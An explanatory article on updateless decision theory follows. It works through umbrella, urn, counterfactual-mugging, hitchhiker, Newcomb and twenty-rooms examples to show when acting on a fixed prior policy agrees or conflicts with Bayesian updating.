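# Updateless decision-making and learning from evidence

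## What it means to decide without updating

In updateless decision-making, an agent evaluates its options by the probabilities it started with, even after it has learned more. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences. On the usual Bayesian account, an agent observes something, revises its probabilities, and picks the act that looks best by the revised ones. An updateless agent instead finds the plan that looks best by its original probabilities, covering everything it might observe, and does what that plan prescribes for what it did observe.

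Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, two contributors to the online forum LessWrong, began to work this out in 2009, and the theories developed from their posts are called updateless decision theory, or UDT. The updateless agent and the Bayesian act the same way in ordinary problems but differently in some unusual ones.

### An umbrella and a forecast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. She prefers to have it with her only if it rains. Her two possible *acts* are to take it and to leave it at home. If we add a weather forecast, which she reads before she goes out, and some invented numbers, we can use the example to define everything the two decision rules need.

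Before she looks at the forecast, the walker has a view about the weather and about how far forecasters deserve her trust:

| | Forecast says rain | Forecast says dry |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| It stays dry | 0.10 | 0.50 |

These four numbers are her *prior*, the probabilities she assigns before making the observation. Under this prior, the chance of rain is 40 percent. Each cell is a possible world, described in only as much detail as the example needs. The forecast is her *observation*, and each column of the table is a *branch*, the set of worlds in which she makes one particular observation. If she had also tapped the barometer and looked out of the window, the whole sequence of observations would be her *observation history*.

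Utility is a number for how much she likes an outcome. Suppose she assigns 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 8 to a dry walk with the umbrella, 6 to rain with the umbrella and 0 to a soaking. The *expected utility* of an act is the probability-weighted average of the utilities it might lead to. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2 under the prior alone, and leaving it has 0.6 × 10 = 6. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the orthodox view is that an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the highest expected utility. So if there were no forecast, she should take the umbrella.

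Now she reads that the day will be dry. The standard way to revise her probabilities is *conditionalization*, also called Bayesian updating. *Bayesian Epistemology*, another entry in the same encyclopedia, describes the procedure as setting the probability of every possibility the evidence rules out to zero and scaling up the rest so that they total 1 again. This removes the left-hand column and leaves 0.10 for rain and 0.50 for dry. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives a one-in-six chance of rain. Under these new probabilities, called her *posterior*, leaving the umbrella scores about 8.3 and taking it about 7.7, so she leaves it. Had the forecast been for rain, her posterior for rain would have been three in four, and she would have taken the umbrella, which would have scored 6.5 against 2.5 for leaving it.

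A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation history. With two forecasts and two acts, there are four policies, and she can score each without conditionalizing on anything. A policy's *prior expected utility* is its average utility over all four cells of the table, weighted by their prior probabilities. For the policy of heeding the forecast, the prior expected utility is 0.30 × 6 + 0.10 × 8 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.50 × 10 = 7.6.

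| Policy | Forecast says rain | Forecast says dry | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heed the forecast | take | leave | 7.6 |
| Always take | take | take | 7.2 |
| Always leave | leave | leave | 6.0 |
| Defy the forecast | leave | take | 5.6 |

The top row wins, and for a dry forecast it prescribes leaving the umbrella at home, which is also what the posterior recommended.

An updateless walker can still act on the evidence. She can choose any row of the table, and in the best row what she does depends on the morning's forecast. A walker who ignored the forecast would be limited to the two middle rows.

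### The two rules side by side

An *updateful* agent that has made observation *o* computes, for every act *a*, the sum over possible worlds *w* of

P(*w* given *o*) × U(*a* in *w*)

and performs the act with the highest total. An *updateless* agent computes, for every policy *π*, the sum over possible worlds of

P(*w*) × U(*π* in *w*)

finds the policy with the highest total, and performs the act that this policy assigns to *o*.

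The updating rule scores single acts using posterior probabilities, while the updateless rule scores whole policies using prior probabilities. An agent that scored single acts using its prior would take the umbrella every day, whatever it had seen. But a policy specifies an act for each possible observation, so an agent can choose a policy using its prior and still respond to what it sees.

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), posted under the name AlephNeil, draws the contrast in much the same way. The ordinary method multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the data, rescales the result into a posterior, and maximizes expected utility under that posterior. UDT drops the conditioning and maximizes *unconditional* expected utility, which is all that "updateless" means. When a reader complained that only one sentence of the post described what UDT is, AlephNeil replied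 that there did not seem to be very much to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, gives an equally brief definition in *Updateless decision theories* (2016). He adds that the two principles yield identical policies in normal problems but can yield different ones where the world contains, for instance, a reliable predictor of the agent's choices.

The agent does not need to have planned beforehand. The walker can read the forecast first and then ask which policy would have scored best by the prior she held at breakfast. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) describes a UDT agent as one that acts as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of them all in advance. "Prior" therefore refers to the probabilities used in the calculation, not to when the agent performs it.

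### McAllister's formula

Dai presented his theory abstractly, as a design for the decision algorithm of an artificial intelligence with access to its own source code. The tidiest version is Tyrrell McAllister's short note *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, which gives the mathematics with almost none of the motivation.

The agent in this setting is an algorithm that receives an input X and returns an output Y. The input holds everything the agent remembers and perceives, so it plays the part of the observation history, and a mapping *f* from inputs to outputs is a policy. Worlds are programs too. Each program that the agent cares about may at some point call the agent's algorithm, feed it an input and carry on according to the answer. A complete run of such a program is an execution history, a record of everything that happens in that world. Let E stand for a sequence of execution histories,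 one for each program on the agent's list, and let U(E) be the utility of that sequence. The last ingredient is M(*f*, E), the probability that the programs would run in just the way E describes if the agent were to implement the mapping *f*. Then the expected utility of the mapping is

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E), summed over all sequences E.

The algorithm calculates the expected utility of every mapping and selects the one with the highest value. This selection is the larger part of the computation, and it doesn't use the input. The algorithm then returns the output that the selected mapping assigns to its input. McAllister points out that if the algorithm remembers the selected mapping, it never needs to calculate expected utility again.

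In this scheme, the walker's four possible worlds become four programs. Once she fixes the policy of heeding the forecast, each program can run in only one way, so M assigns probability 1 to a single sequence of four histories. The utility of that sequence is 7.6.

The prior is inside U, so it still counts even though M plays no role here. Dai explains in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) that an agent unsure which program its universe corresponds to needs preferences about all of the candidates. If what it wants in one of them does not depend on what happens in another, those preferences reduce to a probability distribution over the programs plus a utility function for each. The walker's 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.50 are the probabilities in that distribution. M represents uncertainty about what a program will do when it runs, which an agent can have even when it knows the code. The walker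 has no such uncertainty, but an agent that deals with a predictor may have a lot, because it has to judge how the predictor's program would respond to different mappings.

Dai called M a "mathematical intuition", assumed that the agent had one, and listed how the agent arrives at it as an open problem. McAllister also leaves this open. The LessWrong wiki entry still describes logical uncertainty (probability for mathematical facts one has not yet worked out) as lacking a proper formal theory. So the formula is best read as a specification of the right answer rather than a program that can be run.

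M also includes a claim about consequences, which is separate from the claim about updating. For Dai, the consequences of returning Y on input X extend to every program that calls the same algorithm with the same input, and to any program whose behaviour is logically tied to it. If a predictor runs a copy of the agent, the agent's choice settles what the copy does. One can hold a view like this and still update. Yudkowsky treats his timeless decision theory, a rival to UDT with very similar motivations, as updateful.

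### Where the theory came from

The thought experiment came before the theory. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009), Nesov imagined that Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, asks an agent for $100 after the agent loses a coin toss. He invited readers to judge the request as they would have before the toss, when being disposed to pay after a loss was part of a very good bet.

Dai's post followed on August 13. He said he was trying to combine ideas already circulating on the forum with a few of his own, because Yudkowsky showed little sign of publishing timeless decision theory soon. The name UDT came later, and Yudkowsky credits Dai and Nesov as the theory's coinventors.

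The theory in that first post differs from the formula above only in that the agent compares single outputs. When it receives input X, it works out how the programs would run if it returned each possible output Y *on that input*, and chooses the Y with the highest expected utility. This was already updateless. Dai observed that programs make no difference to the comparison if they never supply the input X and don't depend on the answer in any other way. The agent can therefore ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

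Choosing one output at a time has a flaw, which Dai reported in February 2010. The LessWrong wiki entry illustrates it with a coin. Someone tosses the coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The same person also simulates what the agent would have answered had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. The agent should say $20 whatever it sees. But an agent that has seen heads, and is choosing only its answer to heads, has to estimate what it would have said to tails. Suppose it treats the two answers as independent and gives probability *q* to its having said $10. Then asking for $10 is worth 10*q* and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − *q*), so it will ask for $10 whenever *q* is above two thirds. The same reasoning applies if it sees tails. The agent can therefore end up with $10 whichever way the coin lands, because it expected itself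 to ask for $10, and that expectation will have been correct.

Dai fixed this by having the agent choose the whole mapping at once. There are four mappings from heads and tails to the two sums. Asking for $20 both times yields $20, asking for $10 both times yields $10, and the two mixed mappings yield nothing, so the agent picks the first and doesn't need to guess its own behaviour. Dai named the revised theory UDT1.1, and the original became UDT1. McAllister's formula for EU(*f*) expresses the revised version.

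It also shows what is odd about the approach. The walker who reads a dry forecast leaves her umbrella at home, like anyone else. But her calculation still puts the chance of rain at 40 percent and still includes the mornings when the forecast was for rain, although she knows this is not one of them. This does her no harm, but Nesov's agent pays $100 for the sake of a coin toss outcome that it knows did not happen. Any agent of this kind uses probabilities it assigned when it knew less than it does now. If it never gives up its prior, in what sense does it learn from what it observes, and what does it lose by keeping that prior?

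## How a policy fixed in advance responds to evidence

The walker's best policy matched the choices that were best given her posterior, and in a large class of problems the two always match. The proof is short, but it relies on an assumption that some problems violate.

### Splitting the sum

The prior expected utility of a policy *π* is a sum over possible worlds. The agent makes one observation in each world, so we can sort the worlds into branches and add up one branch at a time:

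EU(*π*) = Σ over observations *o* of [ Σ over worlds *w* in branch *o* of P(*w*) × U(*π* in *w*) ]

So far only the order of addition has changed. Now assume that the problem is *separable*, which means that the payoff in each branch depends only on what the policy prescribes in that branch. Write *π*(*o*) for the act the policy prescribes after observation *o*. In a world where the agent observes *o*, the rest of the policy makes no difference, so we can replace U(*π* in *w*) with U(*π*(*o*) in *w*). The probability of such a world is also P(*o*), the probability of the observation, times the probability of the world given the observation. P(*o*) is the same throughout the branch, so it comes out in front:

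EU(*π*) = Σ over *o* of P(*o*) × [ Σ over *w* of P(*w* given *o*) × U(*π*(*o*) in *w*) ]

The square brackets now hold the expected utility of the act *π*(*o*) under the posterior, which is what an updateful agent maximizes. Each bracket contains a different one of the policy's prescriptions, so the agent gets the largest total by maximizing each bracket separately. P(*o*) multiplies the score of every act in a branch by the same positive number, so it cannot change which act scores highest. For the walker with the umbrella, the two terms are 0.4 × 6.5 for a forecast of rain and 0.6 × 8.33 for a dry one, which add up to the 7.6 that her best policy scored.

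Statisticians knew this result long before anyone spoke of updateless agents. They call a policy a decision rule, utility with its sign reversed loss, and the prior expected loss of a rule its Bayes risk. The online notes *Bayesian decision theory* state that the rule with the lowest Bayes risk is the one that, for each set of data, takes the act with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. The notes trace this theorem to Wald, Blackwell, and Lehmann and Casella, and the proof again changes the order of summation. An updateless agent therefore maximizes a quantity that is standard in statistics. UDT is unusual in that it still maximizes this quantity when the problem is not separable.

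The derivation also assumes that the policy does not affect the probability of each world, and so of each observation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a paper on when agents would not want to modify themselves, lists both requirements. A branch "behaves updatefully" if the agent's choice there has a negligible effect on expected utility in the other branches and on how probable the branches are. Yudkowsky draws a similar boundary when he describes which problems fairly test which theory. A problem is a fair test of an updateful theory only if the payoff depends on what the agent does given the inputs it actually received, whereas for an updateless theory the payoff may depend on what the agent would do given any input.

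### One draw from an urn

Suppose there are two urns. Three quarters of the balls in urn A are red and the rest are blue, while urn B has one quarter red and three quarters blue. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, draws a ball from it and shows the ball to the agent. The agent names an urn and wins 1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. These are the prior probabilities:

| | Red ball | Blue ball |
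|---|---|---|
| Urn A | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Urn B | 1/8 | 3/8 |

There are two observations and two possible answers to each, so there are four policies. Saying A after red and B after blue wins in the top left and bottom right cells, for a score of 3/8 + 3/8 = 0.75. Always saying A wins in the top row, always saying B wins in the bottom row, and each policy scores 0.5. Saying B after red and A after blue scores 0.25.

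Considering each branch separately gives the same answer. In the red branch, saying A contributes 3/8 to the total and saying B contributes 1/8. In the blue branch, A contributes 1/8 and B contributes 3/8. Picking the larger number in each branch gives the policy of saying A on red and B on blue. An updateful agent that sees a red ball also says A, but it takes one extra step, dividing 3/8 and 1/8 by their total of 1/2 to get a posterior of 3/4 for urn A.

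With a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best rule is always to name the possibility with the highest posterior. As Breuel explains in *Review of Bayesian Decision Theory*, the chance of error given any observation is 1 minus the posterior of the possibility named, so naming the most probable one minimizes it.

### Three draws

The agent now sees three draws from the chosen urn, with the ball put back and the urn shaken after each. The draws can produce eight sequences of colours. A policy must give an answer for each sequence, so there are 2⁸ = 256 policies.

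| What the agent sees | Number of sequences | Contribution of each if it says A | Contribution of each if it says B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reds | 1 | 27/128 | 1/128 | 27/28 |
| Two reds, one blue | 3 | 9/128 | 3/128 | 3/4 |
| One red, two blues | 3 | 3/128 | 9/128 | 1/4 |
| Three blues | 1 | 1/128 | 27/128 | 1/28 |

The contributions come directly from the prior. For example, the chance that the urn is A and yields three reds is 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4, or 27/128. Because the problem is separable, the agent can take the larger contribution for each sequence without scoring all 256 policies. This means naming the urn that matches the majority colour. The total is 2 × 27/128 + 6 × 9/128 = 108/128, or 27/32, about 0.84. No other policy does as well. One that follows the majority everywhere except after red, red, blue scores 6/128 less, and one that departs from it only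 after three reds scores 26/128 less.

The posterior for A is above one half in exactly the rows where saying A contributes more. So an agent that conditionalizes after each draw gives the same eight answers as an agent that chose among the 256 policies using a prior of one half for each urn and never revised that prior.

More draws help the updateless agent as much as they help any other agent. With 25 draws, a policy of following the majority colour, fixed before the first draw, identifies the correct urn more than 99 percent of the time, whichever urn it is.

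A bad prior can make both kinds of agent respond too slowly to evidence. Suppose the agent starts out 99 percent sure of urn A. Each blue ball divides the odds on A by three, so the first takes them from 99 to 1 down to 33 to 1, and they still slightly favour A after four blues in a row. The policy that looks best from this prior is to say B only if the blues outnumber the reds by at least five, and an updateful agent with the same prior would need the same margin before saying B.

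### The posterior as a summary of the history

After 25 draws there are more than 33 million possible sequences of red and blue, and a policy written as a list would need an entry for each. But the posterior for urn A depends only on how many of the balls were red, so it takes only 26 different values, and the best policy can be stated in one line: say A if the posterior is above one half, otherwise say B. An agent can follow this policy by keeping a single number in memory and revising it after each draw, without remembering the order of the colours.

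An updateless agent can also calculate that three reds give urn A a posterior of 27/28, and use that number as a compressed record of the history to look up the right entry in its policy. But it still scores its options using the prior. After three reds, an updateful agent and an updateless agent both say A, but they score the policy differently. The updateful agent gives it 27/28, its present chance of winning. The updateless agent still gives it 27/32, an average that includes seven sequences the agent knows it did not see.

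An agent can also find a good policy without computing a posterior. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes an agent that has to predict draws from an urn and mentions a crude method it could use. The agent generates many random functions from histories to predictions, calculates each function's average score over all the ways the draws might go, and keeps one that scores well. No step in this search conditions on anything, but the function it finds will be close to the Bayesian one.

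An agent can safely use the posterior as a shortcut only where the problem is separable. If a payoff in another branch depends on what the agent does in this one, the posterior leaves out something the agent needs to find the best policy. Demski and colleagues state the general rule informally: "UDT behaves updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to."

### Many steps

Dai's urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them all, one by one, without putting any back. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. After the draw, it scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. It scores 0 if it was certain and right, −1 if it said one half, and a large negative number if it thought the actual colour very unlikely.

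The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In the sample run that Dai prints, the first two balls are red, and the agent's stated probability goes from 1/2 to 4/9 to 3/8. By the time seven balls are out, all five reds have gone, so it gives probability 0 to red for the last three draws and is right each time. Its total score is about −7.98, whereas an agent that said one half before every draw would have scored −10. The policy's total is the same in every run, because the probabilities the agent gives to the colours that come up always multiply to 1/252, the prior probability of any particular order of five reds and five whites.

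This case is easy because the predictions don't influence the draws and the total is the sum of what the agent earns at each step. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* notes that under such conditions each state of information is a separate problem. Often, though, an agent's actions affect what it sees later, so it can't solve the steps in isolation. AlephNeil's solution is to work backwards from the last move using posteriors. This requires that the agent forgets nothing, that the game ends after finitely many moves, and that everything besides the agent's own moves is chance, with nobody predicting the agent's strategy.

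Separability is a looser requirement here than in the one-step case. The payoff may depend on everything the policy prescribes along the actual course of events, but not on what the policy prescribes for histories that do not occur.

### Paying for evidence

Experiments are acts of this kind, since an agent performs them to observe the results. In a version of the earlier example with urns A and B, the agent can buy up to three draws, one at a time, before it names an urn.

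A free draw can't make the agent worse off by its own prior, provided nobody else reacts to its having looked. The agent can always choose a policy that ignores the result, so its best policy scores at least as well as before. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2024) studies the corresponding property of updating rules. It calls a rule Blackwell monotone if more information is never worse for an agent that uses it, and strictly so if there is also always some decision problem in which more information is strictly better. Bayes' law is strictly Blackwell monotone, and Whitmeyer shows that it is the only such rule within a broad class of rules that distort the Bayesian posterior. When there are more than two possible states, the only other Blackwell-monotone rule in that class is the dogmatic one, which holds the same belief whatever happens. A dogmatic agent gains nothing from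 information. An updateless agent also keeps its prior fixed, but it can gain from the draws because its policy responds to them.

How much the agent gains from evidence depends on the problem. One draw raises its score from 0.5 to 0.75. A second draw leaves the score at 0.75 if the agent has to stop there. If the first ball was red, a second red ball does not change the agent's answer of A, and a blue one returns it to even odds. A third draw raises the score to 27/32, but only by breaking ties, because a third ball cannot overturn two that agree.

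So an agent that pays for its draws should not buy all three in advance. It should buy two and then a third only if the first two differ, which happens three times in eight. The table compares this with the alternatives at two prices, in the same units as the prize:

| Policy | Score before costs | Average number of draws | Net score at 0.05 a draw | Net score at 0.10 a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
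| Name an urn without looking | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Buy one draw | 0.750 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| Buy three draws | 0.844 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.544 |
| Buy two, and a third if they differ | 0.844 | 2.375 | 0.725 | 0.606 |

When each draw costs 0.05, the flexible policy in the bottom row is the best of all, but at 0.10 it is better to stop after one draw. The switch happens at a cost of 3/44 per draw, just under 0.07.

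Working backwards leads to the same policy. If the first two balls differ, the odds are even, and naming an urn immediately would win half the time. At a price of 0.05 per draw, buying a third raises the chance of winning to 0.75, so this history is worth 0.70. After the first ball, a second draw leads either to two balls that agree (probability 10/16, with a 0.9 chance of winning) or to the history worth 0.70 (probability 6/16). Subtracting the price of the second draw gives 0.775, compared with 0.75 for stopping. An agent that looked only one draw ahead would have stopped, because the second draw doesn't improve the chance of winning without the option of a third.

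All of these calculations use the prior, so an agent pays for information only when it expects, under that prior, to gain from it. The agent that began 99 percent sure of urn A would pay nothing for the three draws, because it would still say A even after three blues. If it is wrong about the urn, it will not pay to find that out.

### Observations of probability zero

Suppose the agent draws a green ball. Its prior allowed only for red and blue, so the probability of this observation was zero. An updateful agent that relies on conditionalization alone has no defined posterior here, because calculating it would mean dividing by P(*o*), which is zero.

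The updateless calculation still gives every policy a score, but it doesn't help choose what to do after a green ball. The green branch has a weight of zero in the sum, so a policy scores the same whether it prescribes A or B there. If there were a third option with a payoff of minus one million, a policy that prescribed it after a green ball and followed the colour otherwise would still score 0.75 and tie for the highest score.

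This changes as soon as the probability is above zero. Suppose the prior gives a green ball a one-in-a-billion chance, and green balls come only from urn B. Then every policy that scores highest prescribes B after green. The branch adds almost nothing to the total score, but in a separable problem the size of P(*o*) doesn't affect which act is best within the branch. An updateless agent therefore responds to a very improbable observation just as a Bayesian would, and its response is left unspecified only when the prior gave the observation probability zero. Dai's urn also has histories with probability zero. It contains five red balls, so no sequence of draws produces six reds, and the agent's prediction after six reds never affects its score.

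A history can also have probability zero because of the agent's own acts. If the policy is to buy one draw and stop, the agent will never see a red ball followed by a blue one, so what the policy prescribes for that history has no effect. In this case the prior does give the probabilities of what a second draw would have shown, but a policy can reach the highest score without using them. Game theorists often impose a stronger condition, subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points it never reaches. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes dropping this condition as part of the idea of UDT.

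In a separable problem, dropping the condition does not lower the agent's expected utility under its own prior. It can still lead to a worse outcome if the agent buys a second draw by mistake, or if the prior wrongly assigned green balls zero probability. To settle what to do after every history, the agent needs either a prior that assigns every history some probability, including those that contain mistakes, or a separate rule for breaking ties.

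## When the best policy and the best updated choice differ

The sum in the previous section could be split by branch because the payoff in each branch depended only on what the policy prescribed there, and because the policy did not affect the branches' probabilities. When the payoff in one branch depends on what the policy prescribes in another, the problem has *cross-branch dependence*. An agent that has conditionalized then ignores some of the effects of its decision, so it can choose differently from an updateless agent.

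### Omega's coin

The standard example is Nesov's counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for $100 after a fair coin comes up tails. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Treating dollars as utility, we can score the two policies:

| Policy | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Prior expected utility |
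|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +10,000 | −100 | +4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the prior, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, so the updateless agent pays. After seeing tails, the updateful agent conditionalizes and assigns heads probability zero. Paying is then worth −$100, so the agent keeps its money.

To get the general condition, suppose that an act costs *c* in a branch with prior probability *p*, and that being willing to perform it brings a gain of *g* in a different branch with prior probability *q*. Declining brings nothing in either. The best policy is to perform the act when

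*q* × *g* > *p* × *c*

In Nesov's case, the comparison is between an expected gain of 5,000 and an expected cost of 50. An agent that has conditionalized on being in the costly branch sets *q* to 0 and *p* to 1, so it refuses to pay however large the gain in the other branch is.

The inequality still holds in many less favorable versions of the problem. If the coin lands heads only once in a hundred tosses, a policy of paying still gains a dollar on average (0.01 × 10,000 against 0.99 × 100). Omega's predictions can also be imperfect. If they are right with probability *r*, an agent that would pay gets the $10,000 on heads with probability *r*, and an agent that would refuse gets it with probability 1 − *r*. Willingness to pay then adds (2*r* − 1) × $10,000 to the expected payoff on heads. With a fair coin, this exceeds the $100 lost on tails as long as *r* is above 0.505.

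Nesov added stipulations to rule out the more ordinary reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it isn't buying a reputation. The coin is deterministic, so even if quantum mechanics implies many parallel worlds, it lands tails in nearly all of them and hardly any counterpart of the agent collects the prize. An agent that knew of the deal in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused, but in the story it learns of the deal only after the toss. (Omega could also make repeated demands on the strength of one toss, or use an unknown mathematical fact as its coin, and both variants raise difficulties of their own.)

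One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* tried to find an everyday equivalent. A company is selling the last two $100 tickets in a lottery, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys you a ticket. It loses, and he later asks you for the $100. Some readers agreed that you would owe it to him. Others objected that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and none with Omega. Another objection is that Bob might have given you the winnings even if you were someone who wouldn't have repaid him. In that case, what you receive if the ticket wins doesn't depend on whether you would pay if it lost, and the analogy fails.

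Defenders of paying also argued that, before the toss, it was better to be an agent that pays on tails, and that an agent that doesn't pay when tails comes up was never that kind of agent. Their opponents answered that the toss is over and the agent knows it lost. Both sides accept the arithmetic in the table but disagree about which probabilities should guide the choice.

Refusing is harder to defend in a symmetrical version of the problem, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that always refuses gets nothing, so always refusing is worse however the coin lands. Yet an updateful agent that takes its answer on the other side as given will still conclude, whichever side it sees, that paying costs $100 and gains nothing.

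An agent may refuse to pay Omega for reasons other than updating. *Updateless Decision Theory* compares causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, with evidential decision theory, which counts whatever the act is evidence for. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running a simulation, and the agent can commit to paying after the scan but before it learns how the coin landed. An evidential agent commits, on the usual assumption that its choice is strong evidence of what the simulation does. Without a commitment, it refuses once it has seen tails. A causal agent turns down the commitment even though it hasn't yet updated on the coin, because nothing it does now can change a scan that Omega has already taken.

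An updateful agent asked for $100 may also find a reason to pay if it thinks it might be Omega's simulation, in which case the real coin landed heads. If it gives equal probability to being simulated and being real, and cares about the real agent's money either way, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is $4,950 again. According to the wiki entry, causal and evidential agents can both agree with UDT in this way. The argument depends on Omega predicting the agent's answer by running something that has the agent's experiences. Otherwise, an agent that sees tails can be sure that the coin landed tails.

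The two-branch condition also needs extending when the prior contains other predictors. Another commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *n* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of (1 − *n*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing has an expected value of *n* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *n* is below about 0.33. (The commenter who worked this out used a loss equal to a tenth of the prize, and got 9/29.) An updateful agent can ignore No-mega once it meets Omega, but an updateless agent still counts No-mega's share of the prior, which could make paying a mistake. Some readers replied that a reversed No-mega, who rewards agents that would pay, is about as likely as the original, so the two roughly cancel, but this answers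 the objection only for agents whose priors are balanced in this way.

### When the policy affects what the agent sees

In the counterfactual mugging, the coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent's policy is, but in other problems the policy changes the probability of what the agent observes.

In the problem called Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is stranded in the desert. A driver who is an excellent judge of character will take him to town if she predicts that he will pay her $100 when they arrive. He values the rescue at $10,000. Once he is in town, paying leaves him with $9,900 and refusing leaves him with $10,000, so after conditionalizing on his arrival he refuses. But if the driver is never wrong, a traveller who would refuse stays in the desert.

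The derivation for separable problems breaks down at a different place here. The prior expected utility of a policy is now

EU(*π*) = Σ over *o* of P(*o* given *π*) × [expected utility of *π*(*o*), given *o*]

Earlier, the multiplier on each bracket was the same for every policy, so the agent could maximize the brackets one at a time. For the hitchhiker, refusing raises the bracket for "in town" from 9,900 to 10,000 but lowers its multiplier from 1 to 0. If the driver is right with probability *r*, paying scores *r* × 9,900 and refusing scores (1 − *r*) × 10,000, so paying is the better policy as long as the driver is right slightly more than half the time.

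In a comment on cousin_it's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), ata described this in terms of weight. Even though he has already had the lift, the hitchhiker pays so that the worlds in which he gets a lift have a weight of 100 percent rather than zero. He observes that he is in town partly because of his policy. If he conditionalizes on that observation, he treats it as settled and compares only what he can do from there.

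Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes works similarly. One box contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise it is empty. The agent looks into both boxes and takes either the second box alone or the pair. With a perfect predictor, the four policies turn out as follows:

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | What the agent finds | Payoff |
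|---|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take it alone | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take it alone | Take both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take it alone | Empty | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | $1,000 |

When the agent can see the million, taking both boxes would yield $1,000 more, so an updateful agent would take both. But an agent that would do this never finds the box full. The top two policies tie because they differ only in what the agent does if the box is empty, and an agent following either policy never sees an empty box.

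The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticizes this way of thinking as it appears in functional decision theory, a relative of UDT that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. The agent can see a million in the box, but the theory makes this knowledge irrelevant and bases the choice on what the box would contain if the theory recommended something else. Schwarz adds that this supposition is impossible, since it requires a mathematical function to return an output other than the one it does, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under it. UDT has the same gap, because Dai left M unexplained.

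Schwarz's complaint about the visible million is strongest when the predictor is fallible. If it is right 99 percent of the time, one in a hundred agents that always take both boxes will find the second one full and leave with $1,001,000, and no other choice would have paid more at that point. But agents that always take both boxes get $11,000 on average, while agents that take only the second box when it is full and both when it is empty get $990,010. People who accept both facts can still disagree about whether an agent who sees the million should consider the average.

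Threats have this structure too, even without a supernatural predictor. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice tells Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Suppose she loses 100 if he steals and another 50 if she goes after him. Bob steals with probability 0.8 if he knows she will let it go, and with probability 0.1 if he knows she will follow through. Her expected loss is then 0.1 × 150 = 15 if her policy is to follow through, and 0.8 × 100 = 80 if it is to let thefts go. Once Bob has stolen something, however, going after him only adds 50 to her losses. The policy of retaliating is better only because it makes Bob less likely to steal. If he would steal regardless, she would lose 150 with that policy instead of 100.

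### Twenty rooms

In 2009 Yudkowsky published a case in which many copies of one agent make the same observation. An experimenter tosses a coin and creates 20 copies of the agent, each in its own room. After heads, 18 rooms are green and two are red, and after tails, the numbers are reversed. (Yudkowsky used a binary digit of pi that the agent didn't know, but an ordinary coin will do for now.) The experimenter then offers every copy in a green room the same deal. If they all accept, each copy in a green room gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. The agent cares about the total for all 20 copies.

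If the bet goes ahead after heads, the copies gain a total of 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12. After tails they lose $52, because two copies gain $1 each and 18 lose $3 each. Before the experiment, a policy of saying yes has an expected value of 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20, so the agent wants its copies to say no.

A copy now wakes up in a green room. Nine tenths of the rooms are green after heads and one tenth after tails, so its posterior for heads is 0.9. Saying yes therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +5.6, so the copy says yes, as do all the others in green rooms.

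Yudkowsky showed that the conflict doesn't depend on the agent caring about its copies. If the agent wants only paperclips, and the bet creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails, accepting is worth −1 before updating and +0.6 after. The conflict doesn't depend on copying either. *Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory* recounts how a commenter called Psy-Kosh replaced the rooms with marbles. Twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket that contains either 18 green marbles and two red or the reverse, and those who draw green vote on the same bet. The numbers don't change. So if the case is a reason not to update, it applies to ordinary evidence as much as to evidence about which copy one is.

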